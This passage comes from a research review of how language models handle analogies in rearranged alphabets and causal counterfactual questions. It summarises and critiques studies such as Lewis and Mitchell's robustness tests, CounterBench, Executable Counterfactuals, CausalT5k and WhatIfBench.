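They then altered the simplest puzzles by using the rearranged alphabet shown above and by making the steps two letters long, so that in the usual alphabet a b c d would become a b c f. When the task was to sort a sequence, fix it or remove a repeated letter, the whole sequence went up in twos, as in a c e g i. They gave 18 puzzles to each of 121 students at the University of Washington, and 50 of each type to GPT-3.

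The students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. When the alphabet was rearranged and the steps were two letters long, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types, all of which require finding a new letter in the alphabet. Its accuracy held up on the other two, sorting and removing a repeated letter, which only require rearranging or deleting letters already in the string. GPT-3's accuracy also dropped on most types with two-letter steps and the usual alphabet, so the rearranged alphabet was not the only difficulty.

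Before the students took the test, Taylor Webb, the lead author of the original study, predicted that people would also find the altered puzzles much harder. Hodel and West consider that prediction refuted. But in a later experiment by Webb and colleagues with the rearranged alphabet, people did worse with steps of two letters than with steps of one.

Hodel and West conclude that GPT-3 does well only on simple analogies in the standard alphabet, which its training data probably included. Their results are good evidence that GPT-3 depended on the usual order of letters, but weaker evidence that it had memorized puzzles, because a model could learn the alphabet very well from ordinary text and use it to solve new puzzles. Their check of whether GPT-3 understood the changes was also lenient. It required accuracy on easier versions to reach only 30% of the original level, and GPT-3 fell short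 of that on one type.

They warn against drawing strong conclusions from any comparison with people. Adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason about new problems. The same warning applies to their own study, in which GPT-3 did worse than the students. They say they used the students' scores only to confirm that the altered puzzles were reasonable.

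### 28 rearranged alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Mitchell had worked with Hofstadter on an early computer program for solving letter puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell made 28 new alphabets by changing the positions of 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and several more from non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and recruited 263 people online, who solved 14 puzzles each. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

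The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all the alphabets, including the usual one.

| | Simplest puzzles | One generalization | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell in the rearranged alphabets, and furthest with symbols. The averages in the table probably understate the gap between people and models, because symbol puzzles made up 14% of the simplest puzzles given to people but only 2% of those given to the models.

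People solved only about a quarter of the harder puzzles, those with three generalizations, and neither they nor the models did much worse on these when the alphabet changed. On puzzles with one generalization, people's scores dropped sharply when symbols replaced letters. GPT-3 seems to come close to people in that column, but it had an advantage because its average leaves out the symbol puzzles. OpenAI had withdrawn it before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on them.

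Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original experiment with the usual alphabet. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but their human participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the Los Angeles students had. GPT-3's original lead therefore depended partly on which people took the test.

### Moving the blank and reordering the answers

Lewis and Mitchell tried two changes to the digit matrices. In one, they replaced the digits with symbols and left out problems that depend on numerical order. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.2% for GPT-4 and from 71.5% to 70.4% for people. GPT-4 could evidently follow a pattern in unfamiliar symbols as long as it didn't need to know their order.

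The other change put the blank in a random cell instead of always at the bottom right. People scored 77.1%, slightly higher than before, but GPT-4 fell to 47.7% and GPT-3.5 fell from 81.3% to 48.0%. GPT-4 could locate the blank, at least in a simple grid, where it named the position correctly all nine times Lewis and Mitchell asked. One possible explanation for the drop is that when the blank is at the end, a model trained to continue text can solve the problem by writing what comes next.

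The story test used 18 problems from a 1990s psychology study. In one, a mule named Julius thinks some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to pick the better match from two stories about Cindy, who can't afford some records. In the first, she thinks the records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and is disappointed that she can't. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The first is the better match because its events have the same causes as those in the story about Julius.

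GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original sentence by sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. As Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge, 18 stories are too few to show that rewording hurt GPT-4 more than people. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people on both versions, so the effect of story order is better evidence of a weakness than its overall score.

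### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They repeated that GPT-3 could not have learned the digit matrices from the internet, but mainly argued that a rearranged alphabet adds a second task, counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in the list to see how *t* relates to *n*. Language models are known to be bad at counting, so a model might fail these puzzles even if it was good at analogies.

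To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They gave it 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 60 with two-letter steps, all in Hodel and West's alphabet. They also gave 300 of each kind to GPT-4 without code. For comparison, 99 people solved six one-letter puzzles each, and another 97 solved six two-letter puzzles each.

One of the two-letter puzzles changes q a h v to q a h m and asks what happens to k w b f. GPT-4 solved it like this:

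1. It wrote code to look up each letter's position. Counting from 0, as Python does, the first string was 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second was 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It compared the two lists and concluded that the last letter had moved two places.
3. It wrote more code to move the last letter of k w b f two places, which gave k w b t.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or said that the positions mattered. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's when it used code, but it got 21.7% of the puzzles right without it. In the 2025 journal version, Webb and colleagues added a control in which they told the code-running version not to run code, and it scored 22.5%. This shows that running code, rather than some other feature of that version, made the difference. Step-by-step prompting helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people and worse than it did with code.

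The same code-running version did almost as well in a second new alphabet. Webb and colleagues also tested an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before Hodel and West published their puzzles. Without code, it did about as badly as the newer one, so memorized puzzles can't explain these results.

### Errors that follow another rule

GPT-4 made 50 errors on its 120 code-assisted puzzles, so "human level" here means about 58% correct. The table shows where it went wrong.

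| Change | Wrong out of 10, one-letter steps | Wrong out of 10, two-letter steps | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Move the last letter forward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move the first letter back | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix the sequence | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Sort | 7 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4's nine failures at extending a sequence support the counting explanation. In those puzzles, it wrongly assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it. It did measure the step in the only puzzle of this type it solved.

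GPT-4 solved none of the 20 puzzles that involved fixing a sequence, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fit the example. In a sorting puzzle, the example might swap the second and fourth letters to put a string in order, and a solver could reasonably copy the swap instead of sorting the new string. In all, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) fit another valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 with code made mistakes similar to people's.

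That comparison is weak evidence. The 39% came from different people solving a different mix of puzzles, and that percentage depends heavily on the mix, because some types of puzzle have an obvious alternative rule and others don't. GPT-4's rate is based on only 50 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 60%. The journal version gives GPT-4's figure as 38%, which is still close to the figure for people.

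Lewis and Mitchell examined the errors of models without code and found larger differences from people. Of GPT-4's errors, 22% fit another valid rule, compared with 6% of GPT-3's. Misapplying a rule, such as adding a letter when the example replaced one, caused about a third of each model's errors and 15% of people's. People also found more inventive alternative rules, while GPT-4's were all literal, such as "replace the last letter with *e*".

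### Whether the puzzles require counting

Lewis and Mitchell deny that a solver has to convert letters into numbers, or know that *b* is the sixth letter of the new alphabet and *p* the twenty-first. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean and apply them to the list in the prompt, and they wanted to test that understanding. They add that Hofstadter designed the puzzles not to involve arithmetic.

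GPT-4 also took comprehension checks. It always correctly identified the letter that came after a given one, even for letters that had moved, and it correctly identified the letter that came before 97% of the time.

These checks don't rule out a problem with counting, because a model can pass them by finding the letter in the prompt and copying its neighbor. To solve the analogy, the model has to work out how two given letters are related. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters that were at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing from the few possible answers.

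But this result is also a problem for the counting explanation. The test included neighboring letters, so with a score that low, GPT-4 must often have failed to recognize even those as neighbors. That seems more basic than a failure to count, since a person can see that *n* follows *t* just by looking at the list. The two sides largely agree that GPT-4 was bad at recognizing how letters in an unfamiliar list are related. Webb and colleagues treat recognizing these relations as a separate skill that analogy-making depends on, while Lewis and Mitchell consider it part of analogy-making.

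Counting does not explain the other failures either. GPT-4's accuracy on digit matrices dropped by 33 points when the blank moved, although the model could say where the blank was. It also favored whichever story came first. Webb and colleagues did not test code on alphabets of symbols, and their reply covers only the letter puzzles.

### Whether using code counts

The code only turned letters into positions and positions back into letters. GPT-4 still had to decide to use it, write it and find the rule in the results. GPT-4 equipped with code can often solve such puzzles without having seen them before, which is strong evidence against the view that it could only repeat familiar analogies.

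However, the code also removed much of what made the puzzles unfamiliar, because it turned the letters into ordinary numbers (12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17), which are extremely common in training text. A model that converts a base-7 sum to base 10 avoids the unfamiliar condition in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell point out that the code helped most when a numerical pattern was useful, and less with fixing and sorting sequences.

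Webb and colleagues agree that people don't need code to count the items in a list, but they defend the conversion itself as human-like because people often solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one, which is arguably the purpose of analogy. This is a good reason to give GPT-4 credit for its answers, but it does not show that GPT-4 could reason about the new alphabet directly, as most of Lewis and Mitchell's participants could on the simplest puzzles.

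### Children and newer models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from 2024 with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Each person attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with an ordered list of symbols. The models attempted many variants of the same puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

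| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

All four models did worse than the children on the symbols, although three of them had beaten the children in the Latin alphabet. Adults and children did about equally well in all three alphabets.

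Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for the letters one and two places before and after a given letter. The models did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting explanation and could account for their trouble with two-letter steps. But Claude 3.5 did this task about equally well in all three alphabets, while its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. The models were also fairly good at naming the previous letter when asked, yet they did badly on the analogy that required it.

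That last difficulty also appears in puzzles that use the usual alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), mainly a study of how small models represent rules internally, included some of these. After two worked examples, the models could usually change a b c to a b d. When they had to move the first letter back, as in changing b c d to a c d, Google's Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time.

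In the experiment with children, Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens each, which left no room to write out any steps. This makes the results hard to apply to current models. Lewis and Mitchell did not test step-by-step prompting or reasoning models either. They argue that a simple prompt with an immediate answer is the most appropriate test of analogy, but people can take as long as they like to look through an alphabet before they answer. Their paper was published in a journal in 2025 under a title that refers only to GPT models, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*.

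The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's older tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assess how well language models solve letter puzzles. Those tests are good evidence that the models of 2022 to 2024 were much less flexible than people when they had to answer immediately, but they don't show how well a reasoning model would do. A reasoning model can count without code by listing the position of every letter before it answers. Step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4 modestly, which suggests that listing the positions would also help, though it is unclear how much.

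The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from puzzles related to the digit matrices. *I-RAVEN-X*, by Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, made such puzzles harder with longer rules and a wider range of values, and reasoning models handled both changes better than earlier models did. They still had considerable trouble when the contents of a puzzle were partly uncertain. None of these changes puts a familiar sequence in a new order, so the improvement is only indirect evidence about rearranged alphabets.

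## 2023 to 2026: questions about what would have happened

To answer a causal counterfactual, the solver usually has to infer a hidden circumstance from what actually happened, whereas a puzzle in a rearranged alphabet comes with all the new conditions stated. Research on whether language models can make such inferences grew out of an older argument about whether a system that only learns from data can reason about causes at all.

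### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses a correlation that helps to explain the first two: countries that eat more chocolate per person tend to have more Nobel laureates per person.

- **Association** is about what one thing reveals about another, written *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that someone has observed *x*. If a country eats a lot of chocolate, it is reasonable to expect more laureates there.
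- **Intervention** is about the effect of doing something, written *P*(*y* | do(*x*)). Handing out free chocolate would presumably not produce laureates, because national wealth probably explains both.
- **Counterfactual** questions are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. Pearl's example is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and the two years of college he did complete. The notation is *P*(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ happened instead.

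Information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Old sales records do not show what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, because past price rises may have come at unusual times. The shop could find out with an experiment. But even an experiment cannot show how a particular patient who took a drug would have done without it, because nobody can rerun that patient's illness without the drug.

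Pearl concluded that the machine learning systems of 2018 worked only at the first level, fitting patterns in data. He argued that more data or a better fit would not take them past it.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Answering a third-level question requires a model of how the outcome comes about. Suppose *Y* = 2*X* + *U*, where *U* stands for everything unmeasured about a case. In one case, *X* was 1 and *Y* was 5. What would *Y* have been if *X* had been 4?

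1. *Abduction* uses what happened to infer the hidden circumstances. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + *U*, *U* was 3.
2. *Action* changes *X* to 4 and leaves *U* alone.
3. *Prediction* works out the result, 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

A language model that skips abduction and assumes that *U* is 0 will output 8. This mistake is easy to overlook because 8 can be the right answer to a question about intervention. If *U* averages 0 over all cases, 8 is the average result of setting *X* to 4 in a new case. The counterfactual question is about the one case in which *U* was 3.

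The evidence often narrows down the hidden circumstances without determining them exactly. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives the general method for such cases. The method starts with the probabilities of the possible hidden values, *P*(*u*), and uses the evidence *e* to update them to *P*(*u* | *e*). It then changes the equations and uses the updated probabilities to calculate how likely each outcome is. Without evidence, the probabilities stay the same and the question is only a second-level one. Base-9 addition is a question of this kind, so Vashishtha and colleagues do not count it as a causal counterfactual.

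### Causal parrots

In 2023 researchers disagreed about how well language models understood causes. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were optimistic, and promised a new frontier for causality in the subtitle of their paper, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) cites their paper and the "Sparks" paper as evidence that the models had developed some ability to reason. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues took a middle position in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023). They thought that models could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily.

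Pearl dismissed large models on social media as "castles in the air". Zečević and colleagues set out to test whether he was right. They begin with a theorem that makes his point about levels precise by showing that observations cannot settle a causal question without causal assumptions. The chocolate figures roughly fit an equation in which chocolate produces laureates. They also fit a pair of equations in which wealth drives both, and the two versions predict different effects from giving people free chocolate. The theorem seems to rule out causal reasoning by any system that learns only from observations, however large.

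But text contains causal conclusions that people have already reached, and a model can learn these from what it reads. For example, it can learn from Wikipedia that temperature falls with altitude, which a scientist could find out by measuring both on many mountains. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to predict the text. They call such a model a causal parrot. Proving the conjecture would require tracing the facts to the training data and showing that repeating them minimized the training error. They considered this close to impossible, so they only tested how well models answered.

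One test had 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models did no better than 50%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all of them right. The other two rose to 75% and 80%, but this means little because answering yes to every question would score 75%.

GPT-4 answered all 20 questions correctly without being shown any examples. The researchers warn that it may have already seen the questions, because an earlier version of their paper was online and they had sent the questions to OpenAI's models.

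A smaller test bears more directly on the conjecture. Some of its causal chains used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 got all six of these questions right, and 13 of 15 overall. Since the things were invented, GPT-4 could not have recalled the answers as facts. It could have learned from text that causes form chains, but applying a general rule to new words is more than parroting. But GPT-4 did as badly as the older models at reconstructing known causal diagrams, which it could have done by recall alone. So the evidence supports the researchers' doubts about the models' reliability better than it supports their explanation. None of these questions requires abduction, either.

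### Yes-or-no questions with invented words

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, covers all three of Pearl's levels with about 10,000 questions. Its correct answers come from explicit causal models (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, *CausalT5k*, 2026). Some questions agree with common sense and others contradict it, which helps separate reasoning from recall. Vashishtha and colleagues object that some questions assume knowledge of specialist statistical methods, so a model could fail one without being bad at counterfactuals.

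*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events with made-up names such as Ziklo. Half of the answers are yes. In one type of question, two events together cause a third, which leads through several others to a final event. Given that the second event occurred, the model has to say whether the final event would have occurred without the first. The answer is no, because the third event requires both.

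Two doctoral students specializing in causal inference answered 200 of the questions with 97.75% accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT prompt | CoIn prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |

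With an ordinary prompt, most models did no better than chance. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. CausalCoT, a method from the CLadder paper, prompts the model to draw up the causal diagram, classify the question and write the problem out formally. In Chen and colleagues' results, it improved the scores of seven of the ten models, including a gain of 23 points for GPT-4o, although they write that it gave most models little or no improvement. In 86% of the remaining errors, the model had the right diagram but made a mistake working out the consequences.

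CoIn, the researchers' own method, tells the model to go through the events one at a time and then check its work backward. The prompt also includes several worked examples. As with base-9 addition, GPT-4o had most of the necessary ability but did not use it when given only the question. CoIn also helped on questions from outside the researchers' own set, raising accuracy on CLadder's counterfactual questions from 64.2% to 79.0% in tests with Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

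Newer models need less help. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on CounterBench. Scores ranged from 76.7% for Qwen3-Max to 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far above chance but still below the two students' scores.

CounterBench claims to test the top level of Pearl's hierarchy, but Vashishtha and colleagues point out that its questions supply everything needed to answer them. In the example above, the model does not have to infer that the second event occurred, because the question includes that fact. The test is better described as a long exercise in working forward from a change to its effects.

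### Programs with a hidden value

*Executable Counterfactuals*, by Vashishtha and colleagues, forces the model to work backward. Two of its authors, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, had also worked on Kıcıman's optimistic paper. The questions use short computer programs in which one of the inputs is secret. One of the programs works like this:

- It takes a visible number *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8.
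- If *x* is more than 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is less than 5, and *x* × *r* otherwise.
- If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*.

Suppose the program returned 19 when *x* was 16. What would it have returned if *x* had been 10? The result also depends on *r*, so one has to work out *r* from the original run before running the program in one's head with *x* = 10. No whole number times 16 makes 19, so the program must have added, and *r* was 3. With the same *r* and *x* = 10, it would have returned 3 − 10, or −7.

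When a program returns only a remainder, several hidden values may fit. If this program returned the remainder after division by 3, and gave 0 when *x* was 16, *r* could have been 2 or 6. With *x* = 17, the result would then have been 1 or 0, so a complete answer has to include both.

The researchers also made a version of each question that reveals *r*, which turns it into a question about intervention. The table gives the percentage of hidden-value questions for which each model found every possible answer and no wrong ones. The last two rows show the effect of extra training on the smallest model in the table.

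| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

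Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect when they knew the hidden value and got less than half right when they did not, but the models scored below half only on programs with three hidden values. On the others, o4-mini found the complete answer at least 74% of the time.

Some of the drop may have little to do with causal reasoning, because the model may have to list several answers when *r* is hidden but only one when it is revealed. On the simple programs, GPT-4o's score rises from 25.6% to 50.6% if incomplete lists earn partial credit.

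The researchers' word problems help rule this out as the whole explanation. Like the question about the caterer's forgotten delivery fee, each has only one possible answer. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of these problems when it was given the hidden amount and 68.6% when it had to infer it. Inferring the amount takes some extra arithmetic, but a model that solves 93% of the original problems should manage most of that.

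### Better calculation without better planning

To find out where models went wrong, the researchers used o4-mini to score the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5 on planning and, separately, on execution. Planning meant first inferring the hidden value and then using it with the new input, and execution meant doing the calculations correctly.

Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were better at calculation but not at planning. The version with 7 billion parameters scored higher on planning than the 32-billion version on three of the four kinds of program, and higher than the 72-billion version on two. Some models picked an arbitrary hidden value because the problem looked too complicated, which is the same mistake as assuming that *U* is 0. Others split the problem into more and more unnecessary cases, or tried every possible hidden value in turn.

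The planning score treats this last method as a failure, which seems too harsh. If *r* can only be between 2 and 8, trying all seven values and keeping those that give the right output is a good way to do abduction. Under its instructions, o4-mini should give the lowest score only to solutions that start by listing values without using the observed result to narrow them down. A larger model that can try more values might therefore get a lower planning score without being worse at counterfactuals. The finding is good evidence that larger models did not follow the textbook method more often, but weaker evidence that they had no workable method.

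### Imitation and trial and error

The researchers then tried to teach three small Qwen models to do better, using only programs with simple branches. In supervised training, the models learned to reproduce a stronger model's written solutions. In reinforcement learning, they had no solutions to copy; they made 24 attempts at each problem and received a reward only for a complete, correct answer.

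Both training methods worked well on new programs of the same kind, but supervised training transferred less to other kinds. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13.9% to 59.0% on simple branches, but only from 17.9% to 23.3% on programs with three hidden values. On loops, the score fell slightly. On unfamiliar programs, the supervised models often went back to guessing or listing values instead of using the method they had learned. Supervised training also did not help with the word problems.

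Reinforcement learning raised scores on every kind of program and on the word problems, although this training used only code. After it, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the one ten times its size on programs with three hidden values and programs with loops, and did much better on programs with branches. This is good evidence that a model can learn a method of counterfactual reasoning in one setting and use it in another. But the 7-billion-parameter model still solved only 8.1% of the programs with loops. According to o4-mini, its plans for these programs were usually sound, and its errors were in the calculations.

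Reinforcement learning was not always better than supervised training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 44.4% on simple branches after supervised training but only 20.2% after reinforcement learning. This may be because a model that rarely succeeds on its own receives few rewards to learn from.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-4 Turbo

Answers to questions about everyday life and history are harder to mark than programs. *CausalT5k* contains 5,147 short cases at all three levels. Contributors, mostly students, wrote the first cases. Language models generated more in the same style, and a smaller team reviewed them. A counterfactual claim can be valid, invalid or conditional. It is conditional if the answer depends on something the case does not specify. One case asks whether Portland would have won six basketball championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. Jordan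 won six with Chicago, but he would have had different teammates and coaches in Portland, so a simple yes is not a correct answer.

Geng and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the counterfactual cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and of three kinds of error.

| Model | Correct | Invented mechanism | Needless "conditional" | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 5 |
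| GPT-5.2 | 59.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 27.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 8 | 12 |

GPT-5.2 scored 12 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model. Geng and colleagues emphasize its hedging. One question described Bob pressing a red button and a machine beeping, then asked whether the machine would have beeped if he had not pressed the button. The benchmark's answer is no, but GPT-5.2 answered that it depended, because the machine might have an internal timer.

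Hedging, however, explains only three points of the 12-point difference, since GPT-5.2 gave a needless "conditional" in 15% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 12%. Fatalism, which the researchers group with hedging as a kind of paralysis under uncertainty, explains another five. According to an appendix, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. That figure cannot come from these 200 cases, because even if every correct answer was "conditional", those and the needless ones would make up less than 75% of the total.

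How the researchers built the benchmark may also have favored older models. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the original cases and sent back for revision any that did not score well enough. Cases that were clear enough for GPT-4o were probably also clear enough for GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model.

Some of the official answers are debatable too. The benchmark accepts that the button caused the beep without ruling out a timer. But it rejects the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, because the case does not compare this policy with others. All six models accepted the claim. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, and an inconsistent standard of proof could be one reason for these errors.

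GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4 Turbo on questions about intervention. In 1,360 cases with a misleading correlation, it mistook correlation for causation 3.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. When a user disagreed with a correct answer, GPT-5.2 abandoned it 12.7% of the time, compared with 37.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. The counterfactual result therefore doesn't indicate that newer models are worse at causal reasoning in general.

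Another of the researchers' findings is harder to attribute to disputed labels. In 1,000 cases, five models usually noticed the flaw in a causal argument, but in about half of all cases they noticed it and still did not base their answer on it. GPT-4o, for example, acknowledged that national wealth drives both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a link between the two.

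### Scoring answers that have no key

Many real "what if" questions can't be answered with certainty. WhatIfBench, by Wang and colleagues, consists of 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. About half are about science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society. The researchers collected them from sites such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and *xkcd What If*. Models answer in prose, and GPT-5.4 scores each response in two ways.

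For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the response into separate claims, lists the causal links between them and checks whether the response explicitly supports each link. The score is the share of links that are supported. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the response from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise, explains the important mechanisms and expresses uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, each expressed as a percentage.

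| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The most common fault in weak responses was a causal gap, a consequence given without an explanation of how it would come about. Some responses also went back to describing the real world instead of the hypothetical one, though GPT-5.5's did so much less often than the other models'.

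A response can get a high process score even if its causal links are false. Suppose a response says that if the Moon vanished, the oceans would boil because moonlight keeps them cool. The link should pass, because the response states both claims and clearly presents one as the cause of the other. GPT-5.4 does the scoring, and its instructions are to judge only what the response says, without using outside knowledge. A true link can also fail if the response leaves it implicit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures coherence and not whether the causes are real. The rubric score offers some protection because its criteria include respect for scientific and historical constraints, but it depends on GPT-5.4 detecting the error.

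An OpenAI model might favor another OpenAI model when judging it. But Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the same six models in the same order and gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score, 65.06. This is good evidence against favoritism, although both judges could still accept the same plausible falsehood. The final scores also agreed fairly well with those of human judges, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans.

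GPT-5.5's 64.62% is not the share of questions it answered correctly, and even a perfect response might not score 100%. Human checkers found that 8 to 11% of the causal links GPT-5.4 had extracted were invalid, and a response can lose points for a link it never made. There is also no score for human writers to compare with.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects counterfactual reasoning. The six models' ranking on WhatIfBench closely matched their ranking on a general index of AI ability (a correlation of 0.94), while their ranking on CounterBench did not (0.37). This is weak evidence because it covers only six models, but it suggests that WhatIfBench may largely measure how well a model writes a knowledgeable explanation. The models could also be drawing on published answers, since the questions came from public websites where people had already discussed them.

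## When the premise contradicts what the model knows

In WhatIfBench, Wang and colleagues found that some answers to "what if" questions reverted to real-world facts. One possible reason is **premise conflict**, where a question's premise contradicts what the model learned in training. Most of the changed rules in the 2023 tests, such as counting in base 9, were unusual conventions that contradict no fact. The main exception was the logic task, which used premises such as "all corgis are reptiles".

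Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France, keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and combine the second fact with the premise. A model that ignores the premise will answer "France".

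### Rain, deserts and vegetables

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt gave the model a premise to assume. Guessing would score 50%.

| Effect of the premise | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
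| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; almost 100% for GPT-5 |

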